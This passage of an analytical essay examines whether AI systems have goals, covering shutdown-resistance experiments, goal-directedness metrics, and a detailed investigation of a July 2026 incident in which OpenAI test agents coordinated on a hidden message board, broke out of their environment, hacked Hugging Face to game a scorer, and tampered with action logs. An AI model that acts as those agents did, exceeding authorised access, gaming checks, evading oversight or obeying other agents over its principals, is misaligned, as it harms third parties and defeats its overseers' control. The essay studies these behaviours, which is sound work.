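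Even the second test doesn't rule out a weak preference for staying on. The models had been told directly to shut down, so their compliance shows only that any such preference was weaker than their tendency to follow instructions. Researchers can look for a weaker preference by offering a choice. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) had a small model choose between the words "KEEP" and "STOP" in invented shutdown scenarios. The researchers cautioned that choosing "KEEP" doesn't demonstrate that the model has a motive to preserve itself.

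### When a change alters too much

Follow-up work in 2026 has mostly been about how to find out why a model did something. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* warns that a test's design can itself produce interesting behaviour, through conflicting instructions or accidental nudges. *Model Incrimination* offers six test situations in which models behave worryingly, so that researchers can practise telling bad intent from causes such as confusion. *Why Did My Model Do That?* reports that careful changes to a prompt or environment were by far the best way to check an explanation. In one case, the model DeepSeek R1 deceived to stay consistent with earlier behaviour that the researchers had invented for it.

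The method's main weakness, identified in the same work, is that an experimenter may not know what a change altered. Ward and colleagues ran into this when GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user mentioned that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, their test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More plausibly, the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, telling a model in the shutdown test that its task is finished may suggest to it that the whole exercise is over.

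Some newer results don't fit Russell's coffee argument neatly. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating the way people protect others, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. A drive for self-preservation wouldn't explain this behaviour, and neither would Russell's argument if the other model was no use for the task. It would help to know whether a model would still step in if assured that the other model was safe.

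### Measuring goal-directedness

The counterfactual tests ask what a system is aiming at. Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly it aims at anything. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing if it helps to predict behaviour. They assume that the system is pursuing a certain goal, predict its choices, and measure how much better the predictions are than random guesses:

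score = average of log (probability predicted for the choice made) − log (1 ÷ number of options)

The system doesn't need to be good at reaching the goal. The method tests every level of competence, from random to perfect, and uses the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a 50/50 guess, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure doesn't distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it.

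A system scores zero for anything it can't affect. The choice of what to measure matters a lot, because with a flexible enough set of goals, any fixed behaviour is perfectly directed at producing itself, as with the twitching robot. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about states of the world, excluding the system's own actions. For a language model, that means looking at the effects of its text.

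One of their theorems shows why the measure can't settle the argument about shutdown. If a system's choices affect a goal only through some intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the step as for the goal. A model that avoids shutdown purely to finish its maths problems will therefore score at least as high for staying on as for finishing. Someone with only the scores might infer a survival drive, so the counterfactual questions are still necessary.

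A low score can also mean that a system lacks the ability to reach its goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result at full ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would take several. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. From this they calculated how tall a tower it should be able to build. If random towers average 15 cm, full use of the model's ability would give 19 cm, and its actual towers average 18 cm, the model scores (18 − 15) ÷ (19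 − 15), or 0.75.

In tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, most didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. A common mistake was taking too few measurements, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. All these models are now old, and agents that can finish a week's work would probably do better.

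A full score isn't always desirable. Everitt and colleagues note that many ethical principles depend on not using every available means, as when someone wants to make money but won't commit fraud. A model that stops its maths when told to shut down may do worse at the maths while behaving exactly as its users want. The measure also takes the goal as given, so it can't show that a model has been working towards a different one.

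### Which goal was it?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Someone watching a mouse run towards cheese can't tell whether it wants that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Changing the experiment can rule out some of these, but a more detailed goal will always fit the same behaviour. A tennis player who wins, for example, may have wanted to win, or to win within an hour. On their view, a goal-directedness score shows how well somebody's chosen formal model fits a system.

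Another objection is that standard measures treat the system as the only agent in a passive world. If two mice are after the same cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What each does depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. Similarly, Gemini's behaviour depended on what it inferred its testers wanted.

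In the shutdown test, "finish the maths", "solve whatever puzzle the tester has set" and "do what the user most likely wants" are all descriptions that fit the original results. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of experiments will rule out every description but one. But the remaining descriptions need not all matter for safety. People deploying these models would urgently want to rule out "stay on, whatever anybody says", and the finished-task test made it a poor description of them. Experiments can't guarantee, though, that the remaining descriptions will predict the same behaviour in a situation nobody has tried.

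### The lesson from ape language

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticise research into whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't share. They compare it with 1970s research into whether apes could master human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They think research on scheming risks repeating these mistakes.

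The shutdown studies withstand some of these criticisms better than others. Palisade counted outcomes across thirteen models and several wordings, so its evidence is much more than anecdotal. Russell had also described the theoretical reasoning years earlier. But his theory doesn't predict how often a language model should resist shutdown, or how much a change of wording should matter, so almost any rate above zero could seem to confirm it. The original test also lacked the control that proved most informative, a shutdown after the task was finished.

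UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* reports two further criticisms of such tests. Researchers find worrying behaviour by looking for it, so nobody knows how common it is in ordinary use, and the behaviour often has an innocent explanation. Palisade's researchers say they found resistance on about the second thing they tried, which suggests it wasn't rare. But they accept the more general point, and describe most current behavioural tests as existence proofs, which show that a model *can* do something under certain conditions but reveal much less about when and why it will.

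### A goal or a tangle of habits

All the explanations so far depend on the model having some goal and reasoning about how to reach it. Carlsmith questions this assumption in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*. In a cleanly goal-directed system, one part holds the goal and another works out how to achieve it, so changing the goal would redirect all the system's skill. AlphaZero is fairly close to this. In a messy system, behaviour that looks goal-directed comes from many heuristics and impulses that different situations set off, and there may be no clear line between the system's goals, beliefs and abilities.

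Carlsmith treats clean goal-directedness as a matter of degree and puts people somewhere in the middle. We can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but we also sometimes take a biscuit just because we walked past the jar. He expects the same of AI systems. Varied tasks with unforeseen obstacles favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, while fast work in a familiar setting favours rules of thumb. Messiness alone doesn't reassure him, since people are messy and some seek power very effectively. But he suspects scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness, because a schemer must behave well only for as long as doing so serves its plan.

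Gemini's results fit either picture. On the clean reading, it was trying to do what the user wanted but was unsure what that was. On the messy reading, training had left it with a habit of finishing tasks and a habit of obeying the latest instruction, and the wording affected which one it followed. Either reading could explain why, in the second version of the test, the same prompt led to compliance in 84 percent of runs and something else in 16 percent.

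Developers can fix uncertainty about instructions by stating priorities clearly, but if the cause is a habit of pressing on with tasks, they will have to train it away. That same habit may be what gets an agent through a long debugging session. Thorstad argues that existing technical methods for making agents accept shutdown already reduce performance substantially.

An experiment with twenty differently worded instructions might separate the two readings. Each instruction would say clearly that shutdown comes first and explain how to comply. A model that was only unsure of the user's wishes should respond to all twenty in much the same way. If a model nearly always complied with some but much less often with others, habits would be the better explanation. The wordings that have already given different results don't settle this, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda also told the models which command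 to run to comply.

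## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: what were the agents trying to do?

Shutdown tests are small and artificial, and researchers design them to look for resistance. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was much larger, and nobody had planned it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. Hundreds of them left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for something that would improve their chances of a passing score.

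The fullest account of the agents' reasons comes from two METR staff members and a scientist from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Each agent's task was to exploit a specific weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be done in the required way.

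### A false belief about the scorer

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they got the answer and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness. People at first thought the agents wanted the answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gave this as the motive, and Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says she assumed the same before she joined the investigation.

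The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI wasn't running any such check, and the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the answers they already had.

This makes it hard to explain the attack without mentioning the agents' beliefs. Someone who knew how the scoring really worked, and assumed the agents would take the easiest route to a pass, would have predicted that they would submit their answers and stop. To predict that they would look for information about the scorer, one would also need to know what they believed the scorer was. On the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, this is the kind of evidence that was missing for Isabella's party in Smallville.

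### The reasons they gave

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and label every motive it found. Most agents had several:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
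| Access or shared resources that might be useful more generally | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the software in its task reset | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

The model judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The two motives overlap, because records of other attempts might show how the scorer had treated them. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. One of the attack's main coordinators reasoned that even the logs of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it could "help broader ecosystem".

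Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Many recognised that it wasn't. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another admitted that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". The intrusion therefore can't be explained by a belief like the one Gemini sometimes seemed to have in the shutdown tests, that getting round the shutdown was part of the puzzle.

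Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another considered emailing a real person to ask for access to some data, and asked the message board for consent. A third vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed it was apparently the same one that had found the first way into Hugging Face. That inconsistency looks more like what Carlsmith calls messy goal-directedness, in which different situations set off different habits, than like a system that judges every action by its chance of passing a test.

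At least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent managed it, apparently in small tests. When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about hiding anything from people. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling people what was going on, and none in which an agent tried.

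### How far to trust these findings

All 100 agents joined in the same hour, when news of a breakthrough was spreading on the board. They are therefore not a random sample, and agents that joined earlier or later may have had a different mix of motives.

There was also far too much material for the three investigators to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents involved. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better intentioned or better coordinated than they were. The investigators didn't have time to check its motive labels in detail, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

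Even if we read an agent's reasoning accurately, we might not learn why it acted, since a model can write down a reason that had little effect on what it did. But the reasoning is worth taking seriously here, because the agents made little effort to disguise it even while they were trying to disguise their actions. Their behaviour also sometimes supports it. One important coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software in its task, and assigned other agents to find out. When they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as we would expect if the attack was only a means to completing the task.

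OpenAI also limited the investigation. It set the period in scope, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, none of them about how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say that, apart from removals noted in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In the version on METR's site, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

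### Instruction, training or other agents?

The plan to attack Hugging Face can't have come from the agents' instructions, since those allowed only one specified approach. But the instructions did make passing depend on a result that many agents couldn't achieve honestly.

Training is the most likely reason the agents kept going. About 95 percent of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent" and never intended to release. Many agents with impossible tasks were looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board, so they can't have got that aim from the other agents. Soares expected a system good at long tasks to behave this way. But OpenAI removed some details of how the research model was trained, so outsiders can't tell what made it so persistent. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so the problem wasn't confined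 to one experimental model.

Levine (2026) concludes in *Math for AI Safety* that the agents got the goal of hacking Hugging Face from another AI agent, not from a human. The agent that founded the message board had noticed a restricted dataset on the site and asked whether anyone could get into it. Another agent took up the search and found a way in. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

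That is right about where the idea started, but it could suggest that the agents were just following orders. Only 25 of the 100 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 mentioned the scorer. Most of them adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face from other agents because it seemed to serve an aim they already had.

Some agents, though, seem to have regarded a request from the board as a reason in itself to comply. One wrote, "We should obey collective." *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser 2026) says that agents treated the board as an authority, apparently on a level with instructions from a developer. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that this may be because training had taught these agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may therefore have mistaken messages from strangers for legitimate instructions.

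Goals could also outlast the agents that first pursued them. The agent that founded the board had a limited budget, so it gave its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and much more budget left. The newer agent expanded the project and sent out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to it. Somebody who examined any one of those 9 agents might have found a small technical job with no sign of its purpose, because the larger goal was stored in the messages.

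The source of a goal affects what needs fixing. If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, far fewer agents would have had a reason to cheat. If it had kept the agents apart, some would still have tried to cheat, but they probably couldn't have organised anything on this scale. Different training might have produced agents that gave up and reported that the task couldn't be done.

### Helping others at a cost

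A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten called the incident a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI system pursuing task success in unintended ways. This description fits the attack itself quite well, but it is harder to apply to the agents that risked failing their own tasks to help others.

The agents could learn some of what they wanted to know about the scorer only if one of them risked its own run. Some agents volunteered for these experiments, and several crashed or ended their runs as a result. Others passed on information that could arrive only after their own runs had ended, too late to help the senders.

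Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing. An experiment would end its run, but would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. The expected change in the number of passes is:

counting only its own: −0.02

counting everyone's: 200 × 0.01 − 0.02 = +1.98

An agent that cares only about its own score should refuse if it has any chance of passing, and be indifferent if it has none. Only an agent that gives some weight to the others, or to their requests, has a reason to accept.

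The volunteers were often giving up very little. Many had almost used up their budgets. Others had already seen the answer to their task and believed the scorer would fail them for it. One of these had plenty of budget left and hesitated, but then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Having nothing to lose explains why it didn't refuse, but not why it agreed. Another agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A third urged it to honour its commitment because the result would help hundreds of others. The agent that had made the promise then seems to have gone ahead, giving "continuity and fairness" as reasons.

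Agents sometimes put their own tasks ahead of the group. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments prepared its own version, then decided that the information wasn't worth the risk to its task, which it estimated at perhaps more than 20 percent. It cancelled the experiment a few minutes before submitting its answer.

So "it only optimised the given objective" is true only if the objective was something like "as many of us as possible should pass", and nobody had given the agents that objective. They may have acted as if they had it because they were obeying whoever asked, because they had picked up norms of fairness from human writing, or because training had rewarded helpfulness between copies. Wijk and colleagues mention that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If sharing information raised the agents' rewards,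 training would have strengthened the habit in all the copies, since they use the same parameters. Worker honeybees are a rough parallel, because they serve the colony without having any desire to.

Researchers could partly distinguish between these explanations by letting an agent discover that an experiment would help others, without asking it to take part. If agents took part only when asked, obedience would be the better explanation.

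The volunteers were ready to end their own runs, which fits Boudry's view that current AI systems have narrow goals and no drive to preserve themselves. But the agents did not need such a drive to break into another company.

### Gowers on wants

The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to doubt that AI had wants. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he recalls a January 2025 conversation with Yudkowsky in which his main argument was that AI couldn't want to kill everyone unless it had wants at all. He has since changed his mind. Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* quotes his view that the Hugging Face incident and others like it have put it beyond reasonable doubt that AI has wants.

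Gowers isn't claiming that the agents felt anything. By a want he means "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims result from training. This is close to wanting in the behaviourist sense. Cheung sets out how it enters his estimate of the risk:

P(extinction) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it is able to, if it wants to)

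Gowers multiplies three probabilities and puts the first at "basically 100%", so his estimate depends entirely on the other two. The incident is good evidence for the first, but much weaker evidence about the second. None of the motives that Wijk and colleagues list involves harming people for its own sake.

By Gowers's definition, the agents clearly wanted something. They pursued passing scores for days, through many different obstacles, and changed their methods as they learned more. What they wanted is less clear. "I should pass", "we should all pass" and "I should do what the board asks" all fit much of the behaviour, but they would lead an agent to act differently when its own chances conflict with the group's. Gowers's definition also refers to aims that come from training. That may cover the wish to pass but not the plan to hack Hugging Face, since the agents got that plan from one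 another.

Cheung goes too far in arguing that a model trained with a reward is built to be good at getting it, and so wants the reward in Gowers's sense. The CoinRun network was also trained with a reward, and it ran straight past the coin when somebody moved it. Cheung is more convincing about two mistakes people can make when comparing AI with humans. One is to refuse to use the word "want" because the system isn't human. The other is to assume that it is human in every respect, and so wouldn't go to the lengths the agents did in July over a stupid test.

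### Arepo and instrumental convergence

Some people thought the incident confirmed old warnings. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, describes the findings as exactly what people had predicted, in more ways at once than its author had thought possible.

Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, disagrees, and criticises how people have applied instrumental convergence to the attack. He says he isn't an expert in the field. His main complaints are that the thesis belongs to a class of sweeping predictions, made before there was any evidence, that have usually turned out wrong; that people have defined it so vaguely that it may not predict anything; and that, on its most reasonable interpretation, it is a poor guide to how AI systems behave.

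The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. As the thesis would predict, agents with hundreds of different tasks sought the same information and the same kinds of access, and 66 of the 100 were interested in access or resources that might be more generally useful. But staying in operation is supposed to be one of the most widely useful means, and some agents gave it up when others asked them to.

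A defender can reasonably reply that staying on is useful only if it serves the goal, and that an agent trying to help the group might serve it better by ending its run. But then the thesis would have been compatible with either choice. It makes a definite prediction only once somebody has said what the agent's goal is, and in this case people worked out the goal afterwards. Arepo's complaint about vagueness therefore has some force, but that doesn't make the thesis useless. Anyone who knew that the agents badly wanted to pass, and thought that a scorer stood in their way, could have used it to predict that they would seek information and access they weren't supposed to have.

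The thesis also has stronger and weaker versions. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for AI seeking power and disempowering humanity needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. The attack supports a weaker version. The agents took access they had no right to, but they wanted it mainly for a test, and at least one coordinator lost interest in the access when it proved useless for the test.

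Some of the behaviour may not have been instrumental. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) warns that training could give models a tendency to seek power even when it serves no further goal. Such a model might be very good at hacking but very bad at judging whether a hack was worth doing, so it could carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of working. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the hope of finding something useful look a little like this, since they were certainly better at breaking in than at working out whether they needed to.

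### Bad security and borrowed stories

Other sceptics object to the way people talk about such incidents. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has imposed the story of machines that could destroy humanity, and that journalists have mostly accepted it because they assume the people who build the technology know best. Ball thinks critics should challenge this framing, not just argue about how likely that outcome is.

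*Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026), a newsletter by someone who has worked in AI, contrasts two explanations of recent incidents in which AI models hacked outside systems. The first is that the companies' security and testing were sloppy. The second, which the companies broadly share, is that the models are about to escape their makers' control. *Screaming in a windowless van* (Brown, 2026) draws on Sam's argument and says that the "misalignment" of AI is really the misalignment of its programmers.

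These explanations don't exclude each other. Poor security helps to explain how the agents got out, but not why they went to Hugging Face or what they looked for there. Explaining that requires saying what they were trying to do. Ball's point about who is telling the story does apply to the evidence, since nearly all of it came from OpenAI's records, under terms that OpenAI had agreed to, but the investigators' findings were unflattering to the company. Saying that the agents wanted something could also make it sound as though nobody else was to blame.

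### Responsibility without desire

According to Leech and Fraser, an undisclosed number of the agents' actions would have been felonies if a human had taken them. Many crimes require intent, so if a program can't intend anything, it may be unclear whether anybody committed a crime.

One answer is to stop looking for intent in the program. In a 2024 article, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". On this view, a court can treat the systems as a source of risk and ask whether the people who built and ran them took enough care. Balkin had argued earlier that the key legal question about robots is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings".

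The Hugging Face case suits this approach because the agents were all OpenAI's. A court could consider what the company knew without a theory of desire. Wijk and colleagues report that by June 26, agents had gained unauthorised access inside OpenAI and were leaving one another messages. OpenAI began a security investigation on July 5, paused some of its tests, and approved a restart on July 7. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on what it could have foreseen, and talk of what the agents wanted is useful for judging this even if they had no real desires. A company that knows its agents will go to great lengths to pass a test has more reason to expect cheating when the test is impossible.

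Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that holding people responsible for what AI agents do will often not be enough. If a shop employee commits murder, the law may hold the shop liable for careless hiring, but it also punishes the employee, who was in the best position to prevent the crime. Similarly, an AI agent's owner may take every reasonable precaution and still be unable to predict what it will do. They want the law to give AI systems incentives of their own.

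They propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold money, sign contracts and be sued. Suppose an A-corp could gain $10,000 by breaking the law and has a 25 percent chance of getting caught. If the penalty is more than $40,000, it would lose money on average by breaking the law, so AI systems that need its money for their goals would have a reason to obey.

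Arbel and colleagues expect readers to object that machines have no fears or desires for a penalty to work on. They reply that when they say an AI system "wants" something, they mean it in a purely behaviourist sense. Their proposal requires only that the system changes course when a penalty gets in the way of its goals. Goldstein has argued elsewhere that language agents may really have desires, but the proposal doesn't depend on this.

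The threat of a fine works on almost any AI system only if almost any goal requires money or computing power, which is a form of instrumental convergence. If Arepo is right that instrumental convergence is a poor guide to behaviour, the threat will be less reliable. It is also hard to know whom to punish. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of two models, they took over one another's projects, and many had stopped running before the attack ended. A fine that arrived months later would not have deterred an agent that cared only about that week's test. A-corps are meant to solve this problem by lasting longer than the agents that run them and by holding resources that those agents want to protect.

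Another difficulty for deterrence is that a penalty works only if obeying the rule leaves the agent better off than breaking it. The agents in this incident already believed they faced a penalty, because their instructions said that using any other approach would mean failing. But those with impossible tasks expected to fail even if they obeyed, so they had little to lose by breaking the rule, and they put their effort into fooling the scorer they thought would enforce it. OpenAI could have made obeying the better option by giving credit to any agent that correctly reported that its task was impossible.

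## Systems that choose their own goals

OpenAI gave the agents that attacked Hugging Face their tasks, and most of those agents picked up the plan of attack from others, so they set neither goal themselves. Some researchers, though, build programs that decide for themselves what to work on next. Some philosophers think that a program isn't an agent if all its goals come from others.

### Autotelic learning

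Young children will spend an afternoon stacking cups or opening and shutting a drawer without being asked. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Cédric Colas and colleagues have tried to build machines that learn in a similar way, which they call *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". Their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), defines autotelic agents as those that generate their own goals and learning signals. A program that can pursue many goals but always gets them from outside isn't autotelic.

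*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) describes the usual parts of a system that chooses its own goals. A goal sampler picks a goal at the start of each practice attempt. A policy takes that goal as an input, along with the program's observations, so a single network can behave differently when the goal is "fetch water" than when it is "grow a plant". A reward function checks whether the program has reached the goal, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy.

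The sampler needs a rule for choosing. Practising something the program can already do teaches it little, and so does practising something impossible. Oudeyer and colleagues favour the goals on which the program is improving fastest:

learning progress = chance of success after more practice − chance of success now

Nobody can measure success that hasn't happened yet, so most programs use the recent past as a guide:

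estimated learning progress = chance of success now − chance of success a while ago

Suppose a program's success on goal A has risen from 10 to 40 percent, which is progress of 0.30. Its success on B has risen from 95 to 96 percent, which is progress of 0.01, and its success on C has stayed at zero. The program should practise A next. When its success on A levels off, its progress on A falls towards zero and it switches to another goal. It might switch to C if something it learned from A has made C possible.

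Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, describe the result as a curriculum that the program makes for itself, moving from easier to harder goals. A program that looked for novelty instead might get stuck watching television static, because static is always new but the program can never get better at predicting it.

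### A program that predicts its own progress

The formula is hard to apply to thousands of goals, because practising one goal can also improve success on others. Somebody who learns to grow beans will probably get better at growing peas. Repeatedly testing every goal takes too long, but a program that relies on its past record at each goal will miss improvements that came from practising other goals. Earlier researchers often avoided this problem by sorting the goals into groups by hand.

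In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small language model with 248 million parameters. One copy acts. The other reads a goal, predicts how likely the first copy is to achieve it, and learns from the result. This second copy comes to represent similar goals in similar ways, so success at one goal also raises its estimates for others like it. The program estimates progress by how much the current prediction differs from an earlier one, whether it rose or fell, so goals that the program is forgetting how to achieve also get attention.

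At the start of training, the program picks goals at random. By the end, it still does so a fifth of the time, and otherwise picks goals in proportion to their estimated progress. If A, B and C were the only goals, its choices late in training would look like this:

| Goal | Success earlier | Success now | Estimated progress | Chance that the program picks it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 0.30 | 84% |
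| B | 95% | 96% | 0.01 | 9% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0 | 7% |

The random picks are how the program would find out that C had become possible.

Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a text-only world of furniture, plants and animals. The easiest goals are to pick something up. Growing a lion takes several steps, starting with using water to grow a plant, and is impossible if the scene contains no water. Nobody tells the program which goals are impossible. The main experiment had 25,000 goals. About 20,000 were impossible, and only about 25 involved growing a carnivore. A program that chose goals at random would practise one of those 25 about once in a thousand attempts.

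Within 500,000 attempts, the program using MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90 percent in every category of achievable goal. Programs that chose goals at random or relied on the record for each goal did not. A program that used groups defined by the researchers learned even faster. The researchers had put all the impossible goals into one group, so the program spent fewer of its random picks on them.

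MAGELLAN also predicted success on goals the program had never practised, with an average error of 11 percentage points. The method based on records had no record of these goals, so it assumed a success rate of zero, and its average error was 53 points. For growing carnivores, though, MAGELLAN's error was 30 points. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from such a small model and controlled setting to open-ended learning in the real world.

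### What the designers still decide

Gaven and colleagues describe people as learners who "represent, invent, select and solve their own goals". MAGELLAN's program selects goals and tries to achieve them, but its designers supplied the possible goals and the test for whether it has reached one, and they decided that it should prioritise progress. The program can't judge whether a goal, such as growing lions, is worth achieving. In effect it has one given goal, to become good at everything on the list, and it chooses what to practise as a means to that end.

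A language model could write new goals, so the program would no longer need a list. The program would still need some basis for preferring one goal to another, and somebody would have to supply that basis or train the model to have one. People may not choose their own basis either. Gaven and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were free to choose between learning activities tracked their own progress and used it to decide what to do next. Presumably they had not chosen to find progress interesting.

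### Three meanings of "generating its own goals"

People who say that an AI system generates its own goals may only mean that it finds subgoals. The library's language agent did this when it wrote a converter for old dates, and the Hugging Face agents did it when they looked for information about the scorer. Any agent that can finish a week's work has to find subgoals constantly.

They may instead mean that the system chooses what to practise, as MAGELLAN's program does. This choice affects what the system will be able to do later. Researchers have built such systems, but for now someone else usually decides what a language model trains on.

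In the most demanding sense, a system chooses its own goals when it revises its final goals. There is little sign that current systems do this deliberately. What they pursue does change, as when Isabella took up Shakespeare in Smallville or when a developer retrains a model, but in these cases the system does not examine a final goal, judge it inadequate and replace it.

### Is a borrowed goal enough for agency?

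Several groups of philosophers think that none of this amounts to having goals of one's own. Enactivists hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things sustain themselves. Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for "minimal agency", a category that includes bacteria but excludes machines. An agent must maintain the boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by some norm. For a bacterium swimming towards sugar, the norm comes from its own metabolism, because it will die without food. The biologist Johannes Jaeger argues similarly that an algorithm only solves problems that somebody has defined for it, whereas an organism has to work out what is relevant to it, because it must constantly build and repair itself.

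MAGELLAN's program fails these conditions because nothing happens to it if the lion never grows. The enactivists have identified a real difference between machines and living things, but that difference doesn't help much in predicting what a machine will do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no metabolism to maintain, and some ended their own runs to help others.

The philosopher Elena Popa argued in 2021 that human goals are constitutive of agency in AI. She accepts that AI systems can be autonomous in the sense of identifying and pursuing goals. But she thinks their agency always depends on ours, because they rely on the human goals and values in their design. She was mainly concerned with responsibility, and concluded that AI systems can't be morally responsible for what they do. Her account is harder to apply to a goal that nobody intended, such as the CoinRun network's habit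 of going right. She could reply that we recognise this as a failure only because we know what the network's trainers were trying to achieve.

Kantian views require *reflective endorsement*. Kant thought that autonomous people act on a law they give themselves. In Christine Korsgaard's modern version, somebody who feels a desire can step back from it and ask whether it gives her a reason to act, and the action is fully hers only if she endorses the desire. (The phrase "Kantian whole", which List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes from an earlier paper on why robots lack free will, refers to something else. It comes from Kant's account of organisms, whose parts exist by means of one another, and is closer to the enactivists' idea.)

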